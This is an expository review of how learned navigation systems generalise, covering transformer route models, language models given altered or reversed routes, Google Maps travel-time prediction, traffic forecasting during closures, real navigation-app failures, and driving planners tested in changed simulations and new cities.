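Another possible remedy is to change what the model learns to predict. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) points out that a transformer can look back at every earlier token, so training does little to make it keep a compact summary of where it is. The paper's method, NextLat, trains a small second network alongside the transformer to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. This pushes the transformer to keep what matters about the past in its current state, because doing so makes the next state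 easier to predict. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both the next-token and next-state predictions are exact, the current state contains everything in the history that is relevant to the future. The second network is not needed when the model gives directions.

Four models were trained on the original study's random-walk data and tested on origin-destination pairs distributed differently from those in training. Two of the alternatives to ordinary training, multi-token prediction and a related method called JTP, predict several future tokens instead of internal states.

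| Training objective | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 75% random detours | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 97.0% | 85% | 0.65 |
| JTP | 97.1% | 87% | 0.32 |
| Multi-token prediction | 98.1% | 95% | 0.64 |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 95% | 0.71 |

The original random-walk model scored 74% with random detours at the same rate. Ordinary next-token training reached 85% in Teoh and colleagues' experiments, so NextLat does not account for all of the improvement. Their networks were narrower, and they made six passes over the data instead of one because performance had not settled after the first. NextLat scored ten points higher than next-token training, a gain no larger than that of multi-token prediction.

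The advantage almost disappears under adversarial detours. When Beckmann and colleagues ran that test on the released models, NextLat completed 78.5% of rides and the ordinary model 77.5%, a difference well within sampling error. NextLat lost its position less often, on 0.24% of steps compared with 0.56%. All four models were trained on random walks, so the experiment does not show whether a better training objective could prevent these failures in a model trained only on efficient routes.

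### Language models and altered routes

The taxi models were trained only on sequences of directions, but models trained on ordinary text can show a similar gap between solving a task and handling a variation of it. Vafa and colleagues gave eight such models seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it judged further clues consistently in only 21% of cases.

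Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, ran an experiment closer to the taxi study. They further trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with about half a billion parameters, on text about an invented city. The city is a 100 km by 100 km grid with 1,024 named places and roads of different speeds. The first set of texts gave the distance and bearing between pairs of places, and the second described the shortest routes between them.

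The model learned the layout well. Its distance estimates for new pairs of places were off by 0.11% on average. The researchers also set aside 200 places that appeared in training routes, but never with one another. On trips between these places, the model gave the exact shortest route 83.6% of the time. During a trip, a probe could estimate the model's position to within about 3 km on average.

Xia and colleagues then selected 10,000 routes the model had predicted correctly. In each, they changed the road, distance travelled or direction in the step on the fastest road, and had the model continue.

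| Alteration | Next road correct | Later roads correct | Final distance from destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0 km |
| Different road | 11.9% | 62.7% | 27.0 km |
| Different distance | 58.8% | 77.7% | 20.2 km |
| Opposite direction | 43.6% | 74.9% | 56.1 km |

Like the shortest-path taxi model, this model produces excellent routes in ordinary use and its position can be read out, but it fails after one imposed change. Its training data also contained only efficient routes, none of which showed a driver recovering from a mistake. The model recovered better when the change involved points where training routes often turned. Xia and colleagues infer that its knowledge of the roads is fragmented and local. Given the dispute over the taxi model, that inference needs some caution, because they did not test whether the model had stored the roads correctly but lost its place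 on them. The result also comes from one very small model.

Much larger models also fail at an everyday route problem. In *TurnBack*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave eleven language models walking directions, including coordinates and nearby landmarks, and asked for directions back to the start. They drew 36,000 routes from 12 cities and sorted them by difficulty. The easy routes average 925 metres and fewer than five turns, and the hard ones about two kilometres and 13 turns. A program converts each answer into a path on a street map, and the answer succeeds if the path ends within 20 metres of the original starting point.

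Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the easy routes, with a success rate of 14.5%. OpenAI's o3 reached 12.3%, Claude 3.7 9.1%, GPT-4o 6.3% and Llama 3.3 70B 4.1%. No model exceeded 1% on the hard routes. The models nevertheless gave high probabilities to the direction words they chose, averaging 92.5% for GPT-4o on easy routes.

One cause was that models took a verbal shortcut, swapping "left" for "right" and "north" for "south" without working out the path. Suppose the outward directions are to head north and then turn right. The walker finishes facing east and has to start back west, a direction the instructions never mention. In samples from four models, Luo and colleagues found that average confidence was 98% or 99% for answers produced by swapping words and 90% to 93% for answers that showed spatial reasoning, so high confidence does not indicate that a route is right.

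Route reversal is weaker evidence of brittleness than the perturbation test. Nobody outside the companies knows how often reversed routes appear in these models' training data, and the benchmark has no comparable ordinary task that the models completed almost perfectly. The conversion program may also have caused some failures, since Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it does not reproduce every route accurately. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer models may score differently.

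Adding a street map to the prompt helped GPT-4o, but the model still failed on more than half of 200 short, easy walking routes in Toronto. It returned to the start 43.7% of the time with the map and 6.4% of the time from the text alone. Luo and colleagues do not claim to know whether the map improved the model's spatial reasoning or let it read the route off the picture instead.

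## Navigation services when roads close or traffic changes

Navigation services avoid much of the taxi model's problems because they usually search an explicit road graph and use learning only to predict how long each segment will take. When a driver leaves the route, the service searches again from the car's new position. It can still give bad directions if the graph is out of date or the predicted times are wrong.

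### Search with predicted travel times

Suppose a driver wants to go from A to E in a town with three other junctions, B, C and D. The predicted times in minutes are A–B 4, B–E 4, B–C 2, A–C 5, C–E 6, A–D 6 and D–E 7. Dijkstra's algorithm works outwards from A, always extending the quickest path found so far. It finds that the shortest travel times from A are 4 minutes to B, 5 to C, 6 to D and 8 to E, by way of B.

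Now the street from B to E closes. If the service has data on the closure, it deletes the link and searches again. E is then 11 minutes away through C and 13 through D, so the search switches to A–C–E without retraining.

But many of the drivers who normally use B–E also divert through C, so the street from C to E now takes 12 minutes. A model trained on days when B–E was open still predicts 6 minutes.

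| Route | Predicted time | Actual time during the closure |
|---|---|---|
| A–B–E | 8 | closed |
| A–C–E | 11 | 17 |
| A–B–C–E | 12 | 18 |
| A–D–E | 13 | 13 |

The service recommends A–C–E, which takes four minutes longer than A–D–E would have. If its data does not include the closure, it recommends A–B–E. The driver then reaches the barrier at B, continues through C and arrives after 18 minutes.

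Errors in predicted travel time lead to a bad route when they change which route appears fastest. A closure tends to cause such errors because it slows some streets much more than others. If the model instead underestimated every open route by six minutes, the search would still choose the best one, and only the predicted arrival time would be wrong.

### Travel-time prediction in Google Maps

*ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a learned model that Google put into service. The model estimates the travel time for a route "suggested by a prior system" but does not choose the streets. In *Google Maps 101* (2020), Google product manager Johann Lau explains that if the models predict heavy traffic in one direction, the service looks for a quieter alternative. The service also considers whether a road is paved and how direct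 it is.

The model works on "supersegments", chains of about 20 connected road segments that follow common routes. A graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring segments, predicts the time to cross the whole chain. Separate networks make predictions for now and for 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes ahead. To time a long trip, the service uses the current prediction for the first supersegment to work out when the car will reach the second, then interpolates between the two forecasts nearest that time. Google has defined about a million supersegments. For quieter streets, simpler models predict each segment separately.

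The inputs are recent speeds, average speeds over the past 17 weeks for the same time of day and day of the week, and fixed facts such as length and road class. They include no closure or incident reports, so this network's predictions can reflect a closure only through its effect on traffic. The loss function used in training penalises very large errors less steeply than squared error would. This keeps highly unusual trips from distorting the model, but it also gives less weight to the extreme delays that a closure can cause.

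In New York, live speeds alone gave a root-mean-square error (a typical error that weights large misses more heavily) of 42 seconds per supersegment for immediate travel and 70 seconds for travel an hour ahead. The errors were 48 and 52 seconds for historical averages, and 37 and 47 seconds for the graph network. Historical averages therefore predict travel an hour ahead better than live speeds do, but a forecast that relies on history is least accurate when travel habits change.

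Lau reports that worldwide traffic fell by up to 50% when lockdowns began in 2020. Google responded by making its models give more weight to traffic patterns from the last two to four weeks than to older ones. If speeds on a street doubled from 30 to 60 km/h three weeks ago, a 17-week average would be only about 35 km/h now, while a four-week average would be 52.5 km/h. But four weeks contain only four Tuesday mornings instead of 17, so random variation in the four-week average for that time is about twice as large.

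The published evaluation gives little evidence of how well the network performed under this shift. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues trained their offline models on data from January 2020. For live evaluation, they tried to select the regions where the pandemic had disturbed traffic least, to measure performance under regular conditions. In their headline result, the network produced over 40% fewer badly wrong arrival-time estimates than Google's previous system in cities such as Sydney, but this does not measure performance during closures.

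BGR's undated article *How Google Maps Predicts Traffic Slowdowns Before They Happen* repeats the 2020 account in the present tense, including the preference for recent data. Research published since late 2025 puts more weight on giving forecasting models information about events on the road. *Incident-Guided Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting* (2026) argues that past traffic alone often cannot explain abrupt changes, and treats the type, location and duration of accidents and roadworks as useful inputs. *When to Trust Memory* (2026) instead describes a model that retrieves similar past traffic patterns, estimates how far current traffic departs from them, and adjusts its reliance on them accordingly.

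### Forecasts in new years and during incidents

Researchers usually test traffic forecasters on data from a few weeks after the training period, when little has changed. In *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead trained models on data from one year and tested them on the same dates in that year and a later one. Their six datasets cover road speeds, traffic flow, pedestrians, shared bicycles, ride-hailing and requests for city services. For road speeds in New York, they trained on March to mid-May 2019 and tested on the second half of May in 2019 and 2020.

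Performance fell markedly in the later year, and most of the specialised models did worse than a multilayer perceptron, a plain neural network with no built-in knowledge of which places are connected. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Many leading models learn from the data which places influence one another, and some of those links are coincidences in the training year's data. Models that also used the real street layout held up better, as did a small model with fewer parameters in which to store false links. Dropout, which randomly switches off a few of the network's units during training, helped on most datasets with little loss of same-year accuracy. Methods designed for distribution shift did less well than hoped, because they generally gained robustness by fitting the training year less closely.

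May 2020 was during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the New York test is harsher than a comparison between two ordinary years. *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years* (2024) also includes milder comparisons, such as one between 2016 and 2017 readings from the same California sensors.

An accident can change traffic within minutes, unlike the gradual changes from one year to the next. Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Transportation*, cite findings that accidents can lengthen travel times by 37% to 43%. They combined accident records with traffic data from 1,843 Tokyo highway links and about 3,000 California sensors. Their model, ConFormer, passes each accident report along the road graph to neighbouring segments and uses this information to adjust how strongly it responds to sudden changes there.

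The ConFormer paper reports that its model forecasts traffic more accurately than the leading earlier model in both normal and incident conditions. The main comparison gives every model the incident data, so it tests ConFormer's design more than the value of the data. Even with accident reports, an older graph model's forecasts of Tokyo traffic were off by an average of 25.7% ten minutes ahead and 32.1% an hour ahead.

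*A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction* (2026) reports an average error of 6.45% of the travel time during blockages on twelve monitored routes. This percentage was lower than in the model's other results only because blocked trips take longer. The error in seconds was no smaller, so according to the paper, the lower percentage should not be read as better forecasting. For example, a one-minute error on a ten-minute trip is 10%, but if a blockage doubles the trip to 20 minutes and the error grows to a minute and a half, the percentage drops to 7.5%. The paper did not test its incident-free model on the blocked samples, so the results don't show how much training on incidents helped.

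### Stale maps, wrong forecasts and harmful routes

Reports of navigation failures often do not distinguish between an outdated map, a wrong traffic forecast, and a correct forecast that leads to a harmful route. Only a wrong forecast is clearly a failure of the learned model.

The best-documented case of harm blamed on an outdated map is a death in Hickory, North Carolina. Philip Paxson drowned on 30 September 2022 after driving off a bridge that had collapsed nine years earlier. His family alleges in a lawsuit that Google Maps directed him across it (Schoenbaum, 2023, *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge*). The court filing includes emails from a local resident who reported the collapse through the app's edit feature in September 2020. In November 2020, Google confirmed that it was reviewing her report, but the family claims it did nothing further. A Google spokesperson expressed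 sympathy and told the Associated Press that the company was reviewing the lawsuit.

Others besides Google might also have prevented the death. State troopers found no barriers or warning signs at the bridge, which neither state nor local officials maintained. Boston 25 News reported that vandals had damaged earlier barricades, which were missing at the time. But if the family's account is right, Google's road graph still contained a link that had not existed for nine years, and better traffic forecasting would not have helped.

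A navigation app can cause harm even when its travel-time forecasts are accurate. LAist's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017) reports that residents near the Sepulveda Pass in Los Angeles had complained for years that Waze, which Google owns, sent heavy traffic down narrow canyon roads and hampered emergency vehicles. The shortcuts may well have saved each driver time, but the search minimised travel time without accounting for the effects on residents and fire crews.

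During the wildfires of December 2017, a fire shut Interstate 405, and officials said that apps had routed some drivers around the closure into neighbourhoods that were burning and under evacuation orders. LAist suggests that the apps may have favoured those streets because they were empty and nobody had sent the apps the boundary of the evacuation zone. A city council motion gave a similar explanation, according to Orange County Coast. If so, the traffic data correctly showed clear streets, which were empty because everyone had been told to leave.

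The evidence that drivers reached the flames is weaker than the headlines suggest. In USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017), app users described being sent towards the fires. Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017) reports that officials at roadblocks had to turn back drivers whose apps had directed them there. But a police spokeswoman said the department knew of no specific case of an app leading someone to a fire, and called its warning against using navigation apps preventative (Jalopnik's *LA Police Ask Drivers To Avoid Using Navigation Apps*).

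Some cases are hard to assign to a single cause. On 19 November 2023, Google Maps offered drivers returning from Las Vegas a shortcut along a dirt track in the Mojave Desert. *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* (Pujol, 2026) reports that Google apologised, but that an Arizona sheriff issued a new warning about the app in summer 2026. The track did exist, but an outsider cannot tell whether the map lacked the right surface label or the service predicted an unrealistic speed.

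### Assurance for routing

The safest design keeps road connections and traffic rules in the explicit graph and uses the learned model only to predict the travel time on each link. A bad prediction can then produce a slow route, but not an illegal turn or a street that the map does not contain. Engineers can also limit the predictions, so that a one-kilometre segment with a 60 km/h limit never has a predicted time under a minute.

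When a street closes, the navigation service should delete its link from the road network instead of raising the link's predicted travel time. If the service only adds a penalty, the search may still choose the closed street when every alternative is long, and a model that learns from speeds can predict fast travel there because the street is empty. During an evacuation, the service should delete every link inside the ordered boundary, except perhaps for routes leading out. It should also check each route against the latest closures just before giving it to the driver, and again during the trip.

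These checks are limited by the quality of the closure feeds. LAist found that in Los Angeles, reports from field officers passed through several verification steps before they reached Waze. Verification prevents false closures but takes time in a fast-moving fire. At one point Waze had closed 110 road segments, and the city's transportation department had identified only 13 of them, according to Jalopnik. The total later reached about 150, but the company said it was struggling to keep up with the fires (Carrier Management, 2017). A service that waited for official confirmation would have missed most of these closures, but accepting every driver's report would sometimes close open roads.

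Developers should measure forecast error separately on days and streets affected by closures. Lau states that Google's arrival times were accurate for over 97% of trips, but trips disrupted by closures could make up much of the rest. Developers should report errors in minutes as well as percentages, along with the ordinary model's score on the same trips. They also need to know how much longer the recommended route took than the best alternative. In the five-junction example, the difference was four minutes. This is harder to measure on real roads because one car can't drive both routes at once, so developers have to estimate the alternative's time.

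None of this helps when nobody has reported the closure, because the closure feed won't show it. The service can still look for indirect signs, such as phone location data showing that drivers have stopped crossing a bridge or are turning round in front of it. These signs appear within minutes on a busy road, but a week without traffic on a quiet road may mean only that nobody needed to go that way. The method also depends on some drivers reaching the obstruction first, which is a minor nuisance at a barrier but can be fatal at an unguarded drop.

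## Driving planners in changed simulations and new cities

A wrong traffic forecast usually delays a driver by a few minutes, but a planner that misjudges an unfamiliar scene can cause a crash. Researchers therefore mostly test planners on such scenes in simulators. The main tests are closed-loop and change the obstacles on the road, the city, or how accurately the car carries out the planner's commands.

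### nuPlan and interPlan

nuPlan is a collection of recorded drives from US cities and Singapore, with a simulator for replaying them. The planner takes over the car that made the recording. It receives a map and the positions of other road users instead of camera images, so the test leaves out most of perception. In non-reactive mode, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. In reactive mode, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine progress, comfort, speed-limit compliance and time to collision. A planner scores 0 for a scenario if it causes a collision, leaves the road or stands still for too long. The usual test set, Val14, has 1,118 scenarios.

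A planner can do very well on Val14 without being able to change lanes. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, follows the centre of its lane. It simulates 15 candidate paths, at five speeds and three sideways positions up to a metre from the centre, and takes the best. It scores about 92 (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, *Mosaic*, 2026). Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues concluded in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) that nuPlan mostly tests basic driving. Of the 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60, they found that 20 had simulation faults, such as a car that starts off the road, and eight others had simulated traffic that drove dangerously. None of the 51 required the planner to negotiate a lane change.

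Hallgarten and colleagues built their own benchmark, interPlan, by making nuPlan scenes harder. They added traffic cones, parked or crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians to some scenes, and in others moved the destination so that the car has to change lanes. The benchmark has 80 scenarios, ten for each of eight types, and planners may train only on ordinary nuPlan data. PDM-Closed's score dropped to 42. The score of DTPP, one of the two best learned planners in the comparison, dropped from 73 to 25. All but one of the planners scored 0 at accident sites.

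PDM-Closed's score of 42, though low, overstates how well it drove. It scored 62 in each of the three lane-change categories without ever reaching the target lane, because safe and comfortable driving in the wrong lane still earns points. With jaywalkers it scored 48, below plain IDM's 66, partly because it looks only two seconds ahead.

Later interPlan scores should be compared with care because researchers use different versions of the benchmark. *G2DP* (2026) describes a set of 335 scenarios. *World Models as Adversaries* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that PDM-Closed scores 69.64 on a full set and 41.81 on a smaller one. Diffusion Planner, an imitation planner that generates a path by gradually refining random noise, scores 50.07 and 24.75. The use of different sets probably explains why two papers from October 2026 report such different scores for Diffusion Planner, 52.90 in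 *GRID-Planner* (2026) and 24.71 in *ExecDiffuser* (2026). The new planners in those papers score 57.25 and 38.35 respectively, but these figures do not show which is better.

### Fail2Drive's paired routes

The scenes in interPlan are both unfamiliar and harder, and either could lower a planner's score. Fail2Drive, released in April 2026, is designed to separate these effects with 100 matched pairs of familiar and altered routes. Gerstenecker and colleagues built it because researchers using the CARLA simulator commonly test models on the scenarios they trained them on, so a high score may reflect memorisation.

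The routes are in a simulated town of 100 square kilometres. They average 219 metres in length, short enough that a failure usually has one obvious cause. The changes fall into 17 new scenario classes in four groups. The last column of the table gives the average change in score for the four strongest models.

| What is unfamiliar | Examples | Correct response | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
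| Objects that do not matter | Roadworks beside the lane, crowds on the pavement, a poster of a child | Keep driving | −4.4% |
| Reasons to brake | Animals, partly covered stop signs, a braking car without brake lights | Slow down or stop | −7.2% |
| Obstacles to steer around | Cars parked at odd angles, roadworks with missing signs or cones, new objects | Drive around them | −33.6% |
| The behaviour required | A fully blocked road, a wall, pedestrians walking in the lane | Wait or follow slowly | −53.6% |

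Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models and PDMLite-F2D, a driver that follows hand-written rules. Five of the learned models use only cameras, and TransFuser++ adds lidar. PlanT 2.0 and PDMLite-F2D receive privileged information, meaning the true positions of objects, directly from the simulator.

Each model receives two scores. The Driving Score combines the distance covered with penalties for infractions, and the Success Rate is the share of routes completed without a disqualifying fault. The arrows in the table point from a model's score on the familiar routes to its score on the altered ones.

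| Model | Driving Score | Success Rate (%) | Change in success | Harmonic mean | Change in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 24.7 → 24.5 | 39.1 → 31.4 | −19.7% | 30.3 → 27.5 | −9.1% |
| UniAD | 47.5 → 44.0 | 36.3 → 27.6 | −24.0% | 41.2 → 33.9 | −17.6% |
| Orion | 53.0 → 51.2 | 52.0 → 46.0 | −11.5% | 52.5 → 48.5 | −7.7% |
| HiP-AD | 74.1 → 67.1 | 70.7 → 56.7 | −19.8% | 72.4 → 61.5 | −15.1% |
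| SimLingo | 82.6 → 71.7 | 79.3 → 55.0 | −30.6% | 80.9 → 62.2 | −23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | 83.3 → 75.4 | 78.5 → 61.1 | −22.2% | 80.8 → 67.5 | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 87.8 → 73.3 | 85.0 → 58.0 | −31.8% | 86.4 → 64.8 | −25.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (rules) | 95.6 → 94.0 | 97.0 → 95.3 | −1.8% | 96.3 → 94.6 | −1.7% |

The main result is an average relative fall of 22.8% in the learned models' success rates. *BLUE* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, gives the formula as 100 × (M_gen − M_ID) / M_ID, where M_ID is the score on the familiar route and M_gen is the score on the altered one. SimLingo's success rate fell by 24.3 percentage points, which is 30.6% of its original 79.3%. Averaged over the seven models, the success rate fell by 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%.

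The harmonic mean combines the two scores as

HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

where DS is the Driving Score and SR the Success Rate. It lies closer to the lower of the two, and it is 0 if either of them is 0. On average it fell by 16.3%, less than the success rate did, because the Driving Score fell by only about 9%. A car that gets most of the way before making a mistake loses the success but keeps some of its Driving Score.

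Relative falls can make weak models look robust. TCP and HiP-AD both lost about a fifth of their successes, which was 14 percentage points for HiP-AD but less than 8 for TCP. UniAD's harmonic mean for steering around obstacles rose by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13, which is still very poor. Changes can also be measured by failure rate, which for PlanT 2.0 nearly tripled, from 15% on the familiar routes to 42% on the altered ones. For these reasons, Gerstenecker and colleagues based their detailed analysis on the four models that scored above 70 on familiar routes.

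### A blocked road, a printed wall and an ignored vehicle

In the fully blocked scenarios, trucks, vans or hay bales close the whole road, and the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. Every obstacle in the models' training data could be passed. PlanT 2.0 did worst, and its harmonic mean fell by 69.5%. Faulty perception cannot explain this, because the simulator gave it the exact positions of the obstacles. It had learned to drive around obstacles, but apparently not to stop when there is no way around them.

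The wall scenarios use the same 60-second rule, and in four out of five the wall carries a full-size picture of a road. The harmonic means of all four strong models fell from around 100 to 0, which means that none of them succeeded on any wall route. SimLingo, which has a single camera, adjusted its path to the road in the picture and identified a vehicle there. The picture is only part of the explanation, because the models also failed at a wall that was apparently plain brick, and TransFuser++ failed to react although its lidar registered the picture as a flat wall.

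The clearest planning failure is still TransFuser++ planning to drive at full speed towards a vehicle it had detected. Nothing in the model forces its planned path to avoid the objects it detects. Conversely, when Gerstenecker and colleagues turned a parked car to an unusual angle, TransFuser++ often reported the standard angle from its training data but sometimes still steered around the car safely. Good detections are therefore weak evidence that a jointly trained model will plan well. In other scenes perception did fail, and the model detected no object where an unfamiliar obstacle was plainly visible in the lidar data.

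The roadworks scenarios give the best evidence of shortcut learning, because the researchers removed one item at a time. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 without the main warning sign. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0 when the cones were removed, although the large warning sign was still there and the simulator still supplied the sign's position. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that it could have passed in its own lane, apparently because cones stand in a similar place in its training data.

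Some of the lost points make the planners look more brittle than they are. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios when stickers or snow covered part of the sign. The model still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises.

The paired routes are also less closely matched in the group with the largest falls in score. Each route with a blocked road, a wall or a group of pedestrians in the lane is paired with a familiar route on the same road, with no obstacle. The difference in score therefore reflects both the unfamiliarity of the scene and the added difficulty of having to respond to an obstacle. For roadworks and parked cars, both routes contain an obstacle, so the comparison isolates the effect of unfamiliarity much better.

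PDMLite-F2D is used to prove that a route can be driven. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended it specifically to handle the new scenarios, and it does not have to perceive anything, so its small losses do not show that the added difficulty is slight or that rules generalise better than learning.

There are about six pairs per scenario class, and CARLA's images and traffic are only roughly realistic. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results transfer to real roads, but they argue that a model must be robust in CARLA to be robust outside it. This is debatable, because a model trained on real camera images might fail on artificial ones and still drive well on the street.

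### New cities

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) tested planners trained on nuPlan's North American and Singaporean data, without retraining them, on 1,182 scenarios from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco. The scenarios use real traffic recorded by drones. In each one, the planner received three seconds of a recorded vehicle's history, then drove in its place for 15 seconds. The new scenes include parking lots and pedestrian areas, and have far more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan.

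The researchers also relaxed several scoring limits. Under nuPlan's normal limits, the recorded human drivers' score dropped from about 90 to 65, mainly because the rules counted safe manoeuvres in tight spaces as violations. The new limits allow a car to come within half a second of a collision instead of a full second, and to stray up to 3 metres outside the drivable area instead of 0.3. The planners' scores would probably have fallen further under the old limits.

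The table shows non-reactive scores. The last two columns come from a separate test in which the researchers disturbed the car's controls on the familiar Val14 scenarios.

| Planner | Type | Val14 | New cities | Val14, random jitter | Val14, drifting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.87 | 72.57 | 88.40 | 87.08 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92.84 | 48.07 | 76.46 | 70.45 |
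| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.87 | 37.49 | 63.40 | 52.90 |
| PLUTO | Imitation plus rules | 92.88 | 36.74 | 67.87 | 63.39 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.27 | 34.00 | 51.97 | 42.69 |

The five planners score within ten points of one another on Val14, but nearly 39 points separate the best from the worst in the new cities. The paper's most striking figure, a fall of 76%, applies only to Diffusion Planner in Munich, where that planner scored 21.50. The averages depend heavily on Sindelfingen, which supplied 490 of the scenarios. PLUTO scored only 11.94 there, and its average over the other four cities works out at about 54. Diffusion Planner did better in Sindelfingen than elsewhere, and its average without that city is about 29.

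Some planners also scored poorly outside Europe. In San Francisco, PlanTF scored 40.28 and Diffusion Planner 36.80, both less than half their Val14 scores, while PDM-Closed scored 77.77 and CaRL 86.47.

The planners fail in different ways. PDM-Closed mostly gets stuck. In a third of the scenarios, it covered less than 20% of the distance that the recorded driver did. Diffusion Planner caused a collision in 21% of the scenarios and PDM-Closed in 11%. CaRL's collision rate was the same as PDM-Closed's, but with reactive traffic it was higher, at about 16% compared with 10%. CaRL therefore leads mainly because it keeps moving. It made 83% of the recorded drivers' progress, compared with 50% for PDM-Closed. A single score doesn't show whether a car stops too often or hits things, which are very different problems for a robotaxi company.

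Reactive traffic, in which the other vehicles respond to the planner, changes the ranking. It raises PLUTO's score in the new cities from 36.74 to 63.03, and Canevaro and colleagues suggest that the simulated drivers leave it more room than the recorded ones did. On Val14, imitation planners tend to lose points in reactive traffic. *DriveMLP* (2026) suggests that these planners rely on correlations between other vehicles' movements and the right action, which no longer hold once the vehicles stop following their recordings. But PlanTF and Diffusion Planner gained 15 and 12 points from reactive traffic in the new cities, so this cannot be the full explanation.

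### Disturbed controls and the ability to recover

The drift test examines how planners cope with the compounding of small errors. At every step the researchers altered the acceleration and steering rate that the planner had commanded. In the jitter version, each error is independent of the one before. In the drifting version, the error x at step k carries over into the next:

x(k+1) = x(k) − θ x(k) Δt + σ √Δt ε(k)

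Here Δt is the length of a time step, ε(k) is a random number drawn from the standard normal distribution at each step, σ sets the strength of the disturbance, and θ, which is 2 per second, is the rate at which the error decays towards zero. An error typically lasts about half a second, like a gust of crosswind.

The drifting error harmed every planner in the table more than the jitter did, although it was typically smaller. Both tests used the same values of σ, but the drift's long-run standard deviation is σ/√(2θ), or half of σ, while the jitter's is σ. The jitter's independent errors partly cancel, whereas the drift keeps pushing the car in the same direction until the planner corrects it. In one example, Diffusion Planner drifted away from the lane centre over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed in the middle of the lane.

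Canevaro and colleagues describe their findings as a trade-off between imitating recorded driving closely and being able to recover from bad positions. Recordings contain few examples of recovery for an imitation planner to copy. A planner trained by reinforcement learning explores at random, so it often ends up in bad positions and learns to get out of them. The imitation planners had also trained on artificially displaced starting positions, but this practice at recovery was evidently not enough.

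The scores support the claim about recovery better than the claim of a trade-off. CaRL also scored highest on undisturbed Val14, so this measure shows no trade-off. CaRL may drive less like a human, but Canevaro and colleagues did not measure how closely each planner matched the recordings. PDM-Closed is better evidence that the two qualities do not always go together, since Le Large and colleagues note that it does very poorly in open-loop tests against recorded drivers.

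It is also unclear what makes CaRL robust. Its training reward covers progress, safety and comfort, which nuPlan also scores, and it was trained in both reactive and non-reactive traffic. The match with nuPlan's scoring cannot fully explain its robustness, because PDM-Closed selects its paths by similar criteria and lost half its score in the new cities. Canevaro and colleagues tested only one planner of this kind, and they leave the separate effects of the reward, closed-loop training and the planner's flexibility to future work.

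The paper also states that disturbances compound the difficulty of new cities, but in its results they had a smaller effect there. The strongest drifting error lowered PlanTF's score by about 42 points on Val14 but only 11 in the new cities, where its score was already low.

### Rule-based, self-taught and combined planners

Planners that rely on imitation alone have mostly performed worst. Which alternative is best depends on the test, because nobody has yet published results for all the leading types on the same unfamiliar scenes. Le Large and colleagues give the broadest comparison for the 80-scenario version of interPlan, with reactive traffic in both columns.

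| Planner | Type | Val14 | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92.12 | 41.23 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.38 | 24.71 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 85.37 | 36.96 |
| FlowDrive\* | Imitation plus rules | 92.96 | 44.05 |
| GIGAFLOW | Self-play | 93.8 | Not reported |
| Mosaic | Combined | 94.18 | 54.10 |

Mosaic runs both FlowDrive\* and PDM-Closed and picks one of their proposals at each step, unless it predicts that both would cause a collision. It beats the better of the two by ten points on interPlan and by little more than one on Val14, so the combination helps more on unfamiliar scenes. At accident sites, each planner scores 0 alone and Mosaic scores 29.80. There are ten such scenarios, so three or four good runs would be enough to produce that score. Mosaic brings no benefit at construction zones, where all three score about 18.

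Earlier attempts to combine planners had mixed results. In 2024, Hallgarten and colleagues had a language model choose a manoeuvre, such as overtaking, and PDM-Closed carry it out. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, this scored 53 on interPlan, almost as much as Mosaic. It scored 48 with the 13-billion version and only 40 with GPT-3.5, which was below PDM-Closed alone. In the *Shift & Drift* test, PLUTO lost 60% of its score in non-reactive traffic despite its added rules. Rules that reject bad paths don't help when no part of the system proposes a good one.

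GIGAFLOW learned by self-play, with many copies of the same policy driving among one another in simulation and improving through reinforcement learning. Le Large and colleagues note that it used no nuPlan data. Its score of 93.8 on Val14 therefore shows transfer, and it is higher than the scores of planners trained on nuPlan recordings. But Val14 consists mostly of basic driving, and the comparison has no interPlan score for GIGAFLOW. Outsiders cannot easily run that test because the model is closed-source.

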